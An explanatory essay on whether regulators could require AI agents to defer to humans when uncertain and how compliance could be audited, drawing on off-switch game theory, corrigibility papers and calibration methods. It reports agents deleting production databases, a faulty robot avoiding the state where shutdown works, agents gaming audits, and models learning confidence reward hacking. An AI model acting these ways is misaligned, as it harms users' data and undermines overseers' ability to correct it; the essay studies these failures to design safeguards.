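# Could regulators require AI systems to defer to humans when uncertain, and audit whether they do?

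## What a duty to defer under uncertainty would have to specify

An AI system defers when it leaves a decision to a human instead of acting on its own best guess. A spelling corrector that offers three candidate words does this in a small way, and so does an automated car that returns control to the driver. Deferring matters more now that companies sell AI agents, which carry out tasks through many actions using tools such as databases, email accounts and command lines. A user can usually spot and ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may send a payment before the user notices the mistake.

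Some researchers hold that a system unsure of what people want should stop, ask or hand over to a human. A line of theory that starts from a toy model, the off-switch game, shows when this is rational for the system. To turn the principle into law, a regulator would have to specify what the system must be uncertain about, how uncertain it must be, what it has to do instead of acting, and how often it may get this wrong. Until these are settled, an auditor can't test whether a system complies.

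An employee might tell an office agent with access to the company's customer database to "delete the customer records we no longer need" and then go to lunch. The request is ordinary, but a wrong guess could be expensive. Similar cases are on record. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a catalogue of failures compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which includes an agent that deleted a whole database table when a user asked it to "get rid of" one record. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent deleted the company's production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system.

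### Four forms of deference

Someone who can see only what the office agent does can distinguish four forms of deference. The agent may abstain, reporting that it cannot tell which records the employee means and deleting nothing. It may ask for clarification, such as whether "no longer need" covers only closed accounts or also customers who have not ordered for two years. It may seek approval by listing the records and waiting for a yes before deleting them. Or it may hand over the half-finished job to the database administrator with a note of what it has done.

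Asking a question, abstaining and handing off a task differ in who holds the task afterwards. An agent that asks a question keeps control and continues once it has the answer, which is why *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates clarification from deferral proper. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and agents should exchange work, also has separate procedures for the three. Under CHAP, an agent that abstains declares a reason, such as insufficient evidence or the limit of its authority, which opens an escalation to a suitable person. An agent that only needs a detail sends a short question with a set of possible answers. A handoff includes a summary, the current status and any blockers, and takes effect when the recipient accepts it.

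Researchers use "abstain" and "defer" inconsistently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, count both refusals and clarification requests as "abstention". Ji and colleagues reserve "defer" for runs in which the agent only analyses, plans or reports a dry run, without acting or asking a clear question, so in their usage deferring is close to a failure. If a law borrowed either word without its definition, two laboratories could test compliance in incompatible ways.

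### Facts, preferences and permission

The employee's one sentence leaves the agent with three separate kinds of doubt.

Some uncertainty concerns facts, such as whether customer 3117 has closed the account or whether the "last order" field includes telephone orders. The answers don't depend on what the employee wants, and the agent can often find them by looking.

The words "no longer need" create preference uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the person wants. They could refer to closed accounts, duplicates, or everyone who has been inactive since some date, and "delete" could mean erase or archive. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) usefully defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not settle which sequence of actions the user intended. If the company clears out closed accounts every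 January and it is January, the same request may be clear enough.

An agent may also be uncertain about permission. The employee may have no authority to order a deletion, or company policy may require a manager's signature before anyone erases customer data. Knowing exactly what the employee wants does not resolve this. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) separates whether an action is authorised from whether it would do what the user wanted. An agent with valid deletion rights can pass every access check and still erase 400 of the wrong records.

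Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose three triggers for a pause that are similar to this division. A verification gap means the agent cannot confirm the state of the world, and an authority gap means nobody has approved a high-impact step. The third, a specification gap, is narrower than preference uncertainty. It arises when an operation lacks a required input, as when a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. If the deletion tool requires a list of record numbers, the office agent can supply one by guessing, and a check for missing inputs will pass even though nobody has found out what the employee meant.

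Ji and colleagues divide the instruction differently, into what to do, what to do it to, and how far the damage would spread if it went wrong. In the office example, these are whether to erase or archive, which records to act on, and whether the agent is working on the live database or a test copy. The first two are mostly matters of preference, but the third concerns stakes, which can be high even when the agent has no doubts.

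The division matters to an auditor because each kind of uncertainty has to be checked against a different source. The auditor can check a fact against the database and a permission against the company's policy, if the company wrote one. For a preference, the auditor can only ask the employee, who may not have thought about it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* goes further and argues that no check of intent can be conclusive, because the agent's reading can be compared only with imperfect signs such as the user's feedback.

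Test writers avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the imaginary user wants. Each task in Ji and colleagues' benchmark has a single intended safe action, and they concede that an agent may sometimes take a defensible alternative that the scoring does not credit. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a repeatable test, but a pass then shows agreement with the test writer's idea of the user. A factual quiz would not show whether an agent understands what the user wants either, because an agent could know exactly which accounts have closed without knowing whether those are the accounts the employee wants removed.

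### Design advice without a pass mark

Interface designers have had a version of this principle since at least 2019, when Microsoft published *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*. Number 10 of its 18 rules of thumb for AI products is "Scope services when in doubt". A system uncertain about a user's goals should "engage in disambiguation or gracefully degrade" its services. Microsoft's example is the AutoReplace feature in Word, which shows several options when the right correction is uncertain. Because the guideline refers to goals, it is a rule about preferences.

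*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) traces much of its list of guidelines to principles that Eric Horvitz published in 1999. Horvitz proposed that software weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting on an inference against those of waiting for the user. An early draft of the list had separate entries for falling back to a human and for telling the user when to take control. The team found few products that did either, and merged the two into what became Guideline 10.

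The guideline doesn't specify how often a product must comply. Microsoft says the list is not a simple checklist, and its *HAX Design Library* adds design patterns for the guideline, such as "disambiguate before acting", but no threshold. The nearest thing to an audit was the researchers' own user study, in which 49 practitioners looked for examples across 20 products and rated each on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". One practitioner said Guideline 10 was harder to assess without a long period of use and some knowledge of how the product worked internally. Auditors will have the same problem, because they can't tell from outside whether a product acted because it was sure or because it never checked.

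### From legal requirement to certificate

European product law, which covers toys, lifts and machinery among other things, shows fairly fully how a duty becomes something that a product can pass or fail. The legislation first sets an essential requirement. According to the European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook to these rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), such requirements state the result to attain or the hazard to deal with and leave the technical solution to the manufacturer. The wording must still be precise enough to enforce and to let someone assess a product against it even when no technical standard exists.

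A standard then usually supplies the measurable criterion and the test method. The Commission asks one of three European standards bodies to draft this "harmonised standard". Once the Official Journal has published its reference, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Use of the standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove compliance another way, with more paperwork. In either case, the manufacturer remains responsible for working out which risks the product poses.

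The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the law. The European Union's *Conformity assessment* page explains that manufacturers may assess some products themselves, while others need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess them. Only notified bodies can issue certificates of compliance, and only in their own field. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation and require the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product.

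An EU document on accreditation, available through EU Monitor, distinguishes inspection, which is a one-time check, from certification, which involves multiple checks and continuous monitoring. This distinction is useful for software because a developer can change an agent's behaviour overnight with an update. A single inspection would therefore provide little evidence about the product a month later.

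For the office agent, the law might forbid destroying data while it is unclear which data the user means. A standard would then set how often the agent must ask for clarification on a set of ambiguous deletion requests, and describe the mock database on which to run them. The developer or a notified body would run the test, a certificate would name the version that passed, and an authority would later examine logs from real offices. Most of these steps already exist for other products, such as lifts, but the required rate of asking has no equivalent there to copy.

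### What the criterion has to fix

A drafter can define the trigger, the condition under which the duty applies, by the system's confidence or by its situation. A confidence trigger might require the system to defer whenever its estimated probability of having understood the instruction falls below 90 per cent. The auditor then depends on a number that the system produces about itself. A situational trigger might apply when an instruction has two or more plausible readings and the action cannot be undone. A test writer can build that situation deliberately. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use a situational trigger, derived from what the specific operation requires. They also want written policy, tied to particular tools, to specify which steps count as high-impact, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and a manipulative user can get it to treat a risky step as routine. However, any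 such list will miss situations its writers did not foresee.

The trigger would also have to specify timing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that deferral is most valuable before the agent commits to an action and may lose value as side effects accumulate. Liu and colleagues found agents that cancelled a customer's flight, then discovered that no suitable replacement existed, and only then reported the problem, which they call post-hoc abstention. A scoring rule that ignored timing would count this as deference because the transcript ends with the agent admitting difficulty. For the office agent, the rule would have to require deferral before the first deletion.

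The duty would also have to specify which responses satisfy it. Liu and colleagues accept an explicit refusal or a clarification request, but give no credit for stopping silently or for carrying out the action while voicing doubts. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian match the response to what is missing: a question for a missing input, one limited check for an unconfirmed state, a request for approval where authority is lacking, and handover to a human operator if the problem remains. They also measure how many of an agent's stops name the missing condition. Their scheme is more demanding and probably closer to what users need, since someone returning to an unfinished task would rather find a question than a refusal. Default answers create a loophole that the duty would also have to close. In CHAP, an agent's question can carry a default that applies if nobody replies within a set time, so an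 agent could ask whether to delete records and then delete them without a reply.

The duty would have to set two tolerated error rates, one for under-asking (failing to defer when the situation called for it) and one for over-asking (deferring when it did not). Both are needed because an agent that refuses every request never under-asks but does no useful work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore report a safety rate, the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and a usability rate, the share of safe scenarios in which it did the job. When they instructed GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to pause before risky steps, its safety rate rose from 53.3 to 83.3 per cent, but its usability rate fell from 79.2 to 4.2 per cent, or from 19 completed jobs to one. The test had only 24 safe scenarios, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a regulator who looked only at safety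 would have recorded a clear improvement.

Liu and colleagues combine the two errors in a single score. They write tasks in pairs that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one version and abstain on the other. It gets credit only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one quarter. The score is hard to game, but it weights both mistakes equally. An unnecessary question takes the employee ten seconds, while a wrong deletion may lose the company its customer list, so a legal criterion would more sensibly set a separate limit for each error.

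Finally, the duty would have to specify the conditions of use, especially the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, context and a way to ask the user questions. Ji and colleagues ran one model, Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses on the same tasks. It asked the user a question in 31.8 per cent of runs in the first harness and 10.5 per cent in the second. They suspect this is because only the first offers asking as a ready-made action, but they have not tested that. Whatever the cause, a buyer with a certificate for the model alone would have learned very little about how often the product asks.

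### A duty to defer and a duty to oversee

The more familiar legal duty is human oversight. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand, override and stop them. Both duties bind a company, since the law cannot fine software, but they differ in who has to notice a problem. If an agent is about to delete the wrong records, oversight depends on a person seeing the mistake, while deference depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty about which records to delete.

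Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to test human oversight in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but the auditor may approve arrangements that do not work. In an empirical study, the auditor puts overseers in front of a system and counts the errors they catch, which is slow, expensive and hard to transfer from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

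That warning applies to deference too, but the testing is easier, because an auditor can run software through far more cases than human volunteers would sit through. Ji and colleagues tested each of five agent set-ups on 2,208 prompts. Such tests leave out the person who is supposed to answer the agent's questions. An agent could pass by asking every time it should and, once installed, send its questions to a mailbox that nobody reads.

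## When uncertainty about preferences gives a reason to defer

An agent gains nothing by sending questions to a mailbox nobody reads, and the theory of deference explains why. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine built to maximise a person's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for that person) would let the person switch it off. They modelled this as a one-round game between a human and a robot, simple enough to work through by hand. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out that the model fits any system that can leave a decision to a person, so the robot can be software such as the office agent.

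### Acting, stopping or waiting

The robot moves first and has three options for a possible action. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is the human's utility. The human knows the action's value to her, *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. The payoff is *U* if the robot takes the action, with or without her permission, and zero if either of them switches the robot off.

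Suppose the office agent has drawn up a list of records to delete. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the employee wanting all of them deleted, in which case deleting them is worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 to the employee wanting some of them kept, in which case deleting them is worth −20. Deleting them immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent shows the employee the list first and the employee always answers correctly, the deletion goes ahead only when the employee wants it, so asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

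Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for expected value and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice without asking. In the office, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4, which is also the expected damage that the employee's veto prevents.

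Their Theorem 1 shows that Δ is never negative if the human allows every action that would help her and stops every action that would harm her. Under that condition, Δ is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to both help and harm. High confidence shrinks the incentive to defer but does not remove it. If the office agent were 99 per cent sure of its list, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so Δ would fall from 4 to 0.2.

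Waiting helps only because the employee's answer carries information about *U*. However uncertain it is, an agent that can learn nothing more about what a person wants may as well act on the average of its distribution. The office agent would then value the deletion at 4 and carry it out. If the agent switched off at random, waiting would be a gamble between acting and stopping and could never beat the better of the two. Waiting on an unread mailbox doesn't help either, because silence carries no information about *U*.

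### A person who answers wrongly

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car, and write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In the extreme case, a robot that is certain of *U* has reason to wait only if the human never errs (Corollary 1).

Suppose the employee in the office answers wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the right answer is yes or no. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*, and it beats acting only while *e* is below one third. For an agent that puts the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should wait only while *e* is below about 2 per cent. An employee who is wrong one time in ten is worth asking in the first case but not in the second, and neither agent is malfunctioning.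 A law that only required developers to build agents with uncertainty about preferences would therefore let the second agent delete without asking.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original paper the human errs less when more is at stake, and allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β at 10, the employee would wrongly stop the good deletion 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, still more than acting. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives

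Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the value of the action, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty raises the incentive to defer only to the extent that the human can tell good actions from bad. The second term is the value that would be lost if she overruled the robot at random.

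Wängberg and colleagues object that assuming normal distributions and this pattern of error is often unnatural. They show that for any belief and any pattern of error, the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case. (The printed theorem has a wrong subscript in its last term, but the proof has the right one.) If the employee wrongly stops a good deletion at rate *f* and wrongly allows a bad one at rate *g*, waiting is worth 8(1 − *f*) − 4*g*.

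An employee who clicks yes on everything never stops a good deletion and always allows a bad one, so waiting for their answer is worth 4, the same as acting. Any inconvenience in asking then makes acting the better choice. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit of about 2 per cent is almost entirely a limit on wrongful refusals, because bad deletions are so rare that allowing them hardly changes the value of waiting. A regulator would need figures for both kinds of mistake, taken from the people who will actually answer, since the same agent can have good reason to ask one employee and none to ask another.

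### Learning and the price of a question

The original game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but in practice an agent learns about its user. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how this learning affects deference. In its model, the human gives an order each round, and the robot may follow it or do something else. One kind of robot always follows the order. Another infers the human's preferences from the orders so far and picks the action that best fits those preferences. If its model of the human is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if the human sometimes gives poor orders.

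That advantage comes entirely from disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions per round and a human who made mistakes, the robot that inferred the human's preferences followed fewer orders as it learned, until it followed only the ones that were right. Similarly, an office agent that remembers its user might defer often during certification but rarely a year later, even if the developer never updated it.

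An AI system may also be able to learn what a person wants without asking them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about *U*. If there were other sources, a robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. An office agent could do a mild version of this by reading the employee's old emails instead of asking.

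Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, put the learning inside the game. The human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as a preference for one amount of butter in a risotto over another, and the robot estimates a utility function from them. Four cases follow:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot certain of the preferences | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is never optimal |
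| Robot uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal only if the numbers favour it |

With a fallible human, uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not guarantee it. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three others, which represented their uncertainty with different approximations, did defer and made similar decisions. A user could not tell which kind of robot they had bought.

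All of this assumes that asking a question loses no value. Benavoli and colleagues show that if it loses any, a robot that is certain of the preferences never defers, even to a perfect human. In the office example, if the employee makes no errors, the agent that is 80 per cent sure should ask as long as a question loses less than 4, but the agent that is 99 per cent sure should ask only if it loses less than 0.2. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug or touches a couch cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. The paper's optimal robot sometimes acts without asking even though it is unsure of the action's value.

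Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds, one available action is worth −1 and another +1, and the human tells the robot to shut down when it proposes the first. The robot can infer that the first action is bad, but it does better by staying on and proposing the second. The robot defers again if the human has a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the session, because a shutdown order then means that nothing else is worth trying. This matters for a standard because an approval box with only "yes" and "stop" gives the agent a reason to discount "stop".

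### When the model of the person is wrong

An agent can be uncertain over the wrong set of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programmer's sign error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with them. In the example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, the robot's code has a plus sign instead of the minus.

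The faulty robot is properly uncertain about θ, but the plus sign makes it rate the risky action above the safe one for either value of θ, so nothing the human communicates about θ can change its choice. This choice loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever strategy she follows. A shutdown instruction does not help if the robot may weigh it like any other evidence, because the faulty robot ignores it.

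Milder errors have a similar effect. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that the human cared about, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and the human could be better off with one that just followed orders. For example, an office agent whose model of the employee leaves out tax audits may treat an objection to deleting old invoices as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did much less harm. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how well its model would have predicted them. If the model would have predicted them poorly, the robot keeps obeying. Carey replies that this check can fail too, since a robot that mistakes two different actions for the same one will count its predictions as perfect.

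In the office example, an overconfident agent can act when it should wait. Suppose it puts the probability of a good deletion at 0.99 when the right figure is 0.8, and the employee errs 5 per cent of the time. The agent estimates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. In fact acting is worth 4 and waiting 7.4. An agent whose 99 per cent is justified would reason the same way, and an auditor who watches one deletion cannot tell which agent is overconfident. Making every agent very unsure would counter overconfidence but would also lose value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that forcing more uncertainty on it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from.

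### Information that only one side has

Even a perfectly rational human may know less than the system. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human sees everything the AI sees. In one of their examples a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and the person does not. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code pays as follows:

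| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The best they can do is refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, but the average payoff rises to 7/4. Running legacy code without asking loses at most 1, and the person can now infer from being asked that the code is modern.

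Garber and colleagues prove that a party that knows everything the other knows can safely make every decision. When neither party does, giving the person more information can, oddly, lead the best assistant to defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the best assistant always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. Once the person sees the full number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a short message beforehand can also reduce how often it defers in the best arrangement. Garber and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cases are common in practice.

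They still give a reason not to measure safety by the number of questions, since an agent may ask less because its user has become better informed. A requirement on what the request must contain would be more useful. Garber and colleagues show that always deferring is again among the best policies if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. For the office agent, that would mean sending the list with each customer's last order date and account status, not just "Delete 412 records?"

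All these models have one machine and one person. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether the willingness to accept human intervention survives when several agents interact. It could fail if each of two agents expects the other to act without consulting anyone. An agent that waits may then lose the advantage of moving first, so each has a reason to skip a question it would have asked if it were the only agent.

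### Whether a fixed rule is enough

A regulator might reasonably conclude that the law should set a fixed rule, such as "never delete customer records until a person has approved the list", rather than address the agent's uncertainty. A fixed rule works whether or not the agent has a good model of the employee. It also avoids two gaps that Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds in the argument from uncertainty: an AI agent might not value learning, and one that does might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

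Carey's example supports the rule. When Carey hard-coded the robot to shut down on instruction, whether or not it had a sign error, the human had a strategy worth 0.9 on average. Before that, every strategy lost. Carey wants the shutdown function to sit in a module small and simple enough to verify rigorously, so that it still works if much of the rest of the system is broken. Such a module is far easier to audit than a model of someone's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach to making agents corrigible, meaning that they accept correction. It proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all five established criteria for corrigibility across a class of problems that includes an off switch and a way to tamper with the reward. It proposes giving safety objectives their own rewards and ranking them strictly above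 the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them.

Users might not notice a difference either. Milli and colleagues prove that the best preference-inferring robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational, so with a human who never errs, it behaves exactly like a robot programmed to obey. Similarly, an agent with a rule to show every deletion list and an agent that works out Δ each time will leave identical logs, provided Δ is positive for every deletion in the test. An employee who cares only about the behaviour may think the reason for it doesn't matter.

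The two agents behave differently outside the test. A rule about deleting records does not cover overwriting them with blanks or moving them to a folder that empties itself every night. An agent that is unsure what the employee wants has the same reason to ask in all three cases, because Δ depends on the consequences, not the name of the command. Carey encounters a version of this problem. If the faulty robot can avoid the one state in which the shutdown instruction works, it does so, and the human again expects a loss. Rewarding the robot for shutting down made it shut down even when nothing was wrong. Compensating it for the reward it would lose worked only if avoiding that state reduced its reward, and failed if avoiding it brought even a trivial gain. Carey therefore also wants the system to have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, which a rule alone cannot ensure.

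A fixed rule also makes the agent ask when it doesn't need to. If the employee errs one time in ten and the agent is right to be 99 per cent sure, a forced question lowers the expected payoff by about 0.8 per deletion. If the true probability is 80 per cent, the same question raises it by 2.8. The break-even point is a true probability of about 95 per cent, so the rule is worth having unless the agent is reliably right at least 95 per cent of the time when it says it is 99 per cent sure. Few buyers could say whether it is. A fixed rule therefore seems the better requirement for a short list of destructive actions. Milli and colleagues lean the same way. They want robots eventually to judge for themselves which orders to follow, but to err on the side of obedience until then.

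Most of an office agent's actions will never be on such a list, and for those it matters why the agent asks. An auditor can test whether uncertainty is the reason by keeping the command the same and varying how clear the user's wishes are. In one run, the user might say "delete the customer records we no longer need" and, in the next, name the 412 accounts and confirm that nobody needs them. An agent that follows a rule about deletions will ask both times, but one that responds to uncertainty should be less likely to ask the second time. The auditor could also script users who sometimes give a plainly mistaken order, because by Milli and colleagues' theorem, an agent that infers what the user wants behaves just like an obedient one when the user is always right.

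## What calibration and sample sizes can certify

An auditor can identify an overconfident agent from a few hundred deletions, but not from one, by checking its calibration, which is how closely the agent's confidence matches how often users wanted what it proposed.

### Calibration and what it misses

Suppose an agent reports 90 per cent confidence that the user will approve its proposed action in each of 100 cases, and users approve 70. Its confidence is 20 points too high. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because an agent that was right 90 per cent of the time would get 70 or fewer approvals less than once in a million such tests.

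Most agents report many different levels of confidence, so the auditor sorts the cases into bins by confidence and averages the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, which Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, describe as the usual measure in practice:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of cases in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of cases, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin, and acc_b is the share of those cases the agent got right. The agent above has a single bin and an ECE of 0.20.

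An agent that reports an 80 per cent chance of approval for every proposal has an ECE of zero if users approve 80 per cent of them. But its reports don't show which fifth of the proposals it should ask about. A developer could easily build such an agent by measuring the average approval rate and reporting it for every proposal. Passing a legal threshold for ECE alone would therefore be no evidence that an agent defers when it should.

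The Brier score exposes this. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the user approves and 0 if not:

BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*_i − *y*_i)²

Lower is better. When all cases in a bin share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into reliability − resolution + uncertainty:

BS = Σ (*n*_b/*N*)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ (*n*_b/*N*)(acc_b − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

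Reliability is the squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how far the bins' approval rates spread around the overall rate *ȳ*, and an agent can raise it only by separating good guesses from bad ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall approval rate. The third agent in this table reports 95 per cent confidence on three quarters of its cases and 35 per cent on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates.

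| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90%, users approve 70% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Always 80%, users approve 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 95% or 35%, users approve 80% overall | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.16 | 0.0925 |

Even the Brier score is a poor pass mark by itself. An agent gets a perfect score if it deliberately proposes something the user is certain to reject and reports zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this behavior, which they call confidence reward hacking, when they trained models on ordinary question sets for *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. One remedy they discuss is to add a point for each right answer. An honest agent that is right with probability *p* then scores *p*² on average, so it gains by being right more often as well as by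 reporting its confidence accurately.

### From confidence to a decision to ask

Chow's rule says when a system should decline to decide. Suppose a wrong action loses *L* and a question loses *q*. Acting with confidence *p* has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so the agent should ask whenever

*p* < 1 − *q*/*L*.

This is the off-switch comparison for a user who always answers correctly. In the office example, a wrong deletion loses 20, so if a question loses 1, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95 per cent. For renaming a file, where a mistake might lose 2, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A law that set a single threshold of 90 per cent would permit deletions that are too risky and require needless questions about file names.

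Tan and colleagues describe a way to build the threshold into a test's marking. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points.

The rule is only as good as the confidence fed into it, and it does little for the agent that always reports 80 per cent, which will ask either every time or never. To see how useful an agent's confidence is, an auditor can vary the threshold τ and plot two quantities against each other:

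coverage = Pr(confidence ≥ τ)
error = Pr(wrong | confidence ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of cases the agent decides itself. For the third agent in the table, error is 20 per cent at full coverage and 5 per cent at 75 per cent coverage. If an agent with the same error at full coverage asked about a random quarter of its cases, its error would stay at 20 per cent.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two measures that distinguish targeted from indiscriminate declining: the share of errors the system catches by declining, and the share of right answers it still gives. The third agent catches 81 per cent of its errors and keeps 89 per cent of its right answers, while asking at random at the same rate would catch 25 per cent and keep 75 per cent. To calculate these shares, the auditor has to know what the agent would have done in the cases it declined, so Zong and colleagues make the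 model give a best guess after each refusal.

The curve can distinguish products with nearly identical accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records and sent answers with low stated confidence to a human reviewer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. To qualify for the same 76 per cent target, GPT-5.4 needed a human to review 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported only five distinct levels of confidence, and the only threshold that met the selection rule sent every case to the reviewer. But the questions had reference answers, so the study doesn't show whether the same systems can rank their guesses about what a user wants.

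### A guarantee from past cases

Conformal prediction turns scores into a guarantee, even if the scores are badly calibrated. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) first used it to decide when a language-model planner should ask for help. Their method, KnowNo, would work as follows for the office agent.

1. The developer collects 400 past requests and records what each user wanted. For each request the agent lists possible actions, including "something not listed", and gives each a score between 0 and 1.
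2. For each request the developer calculates one minus the score of the action the user wanted, then sorts the 400 results from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the cut-off is the 361st result, because 0.9 × 401 rounds up to 361. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. On a new request the agent keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

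If "delete closed accounts" scores 0.55 and "delete customers inactive for two years" scores 0.35, both stay in the set and the agent asks which one the employee means.

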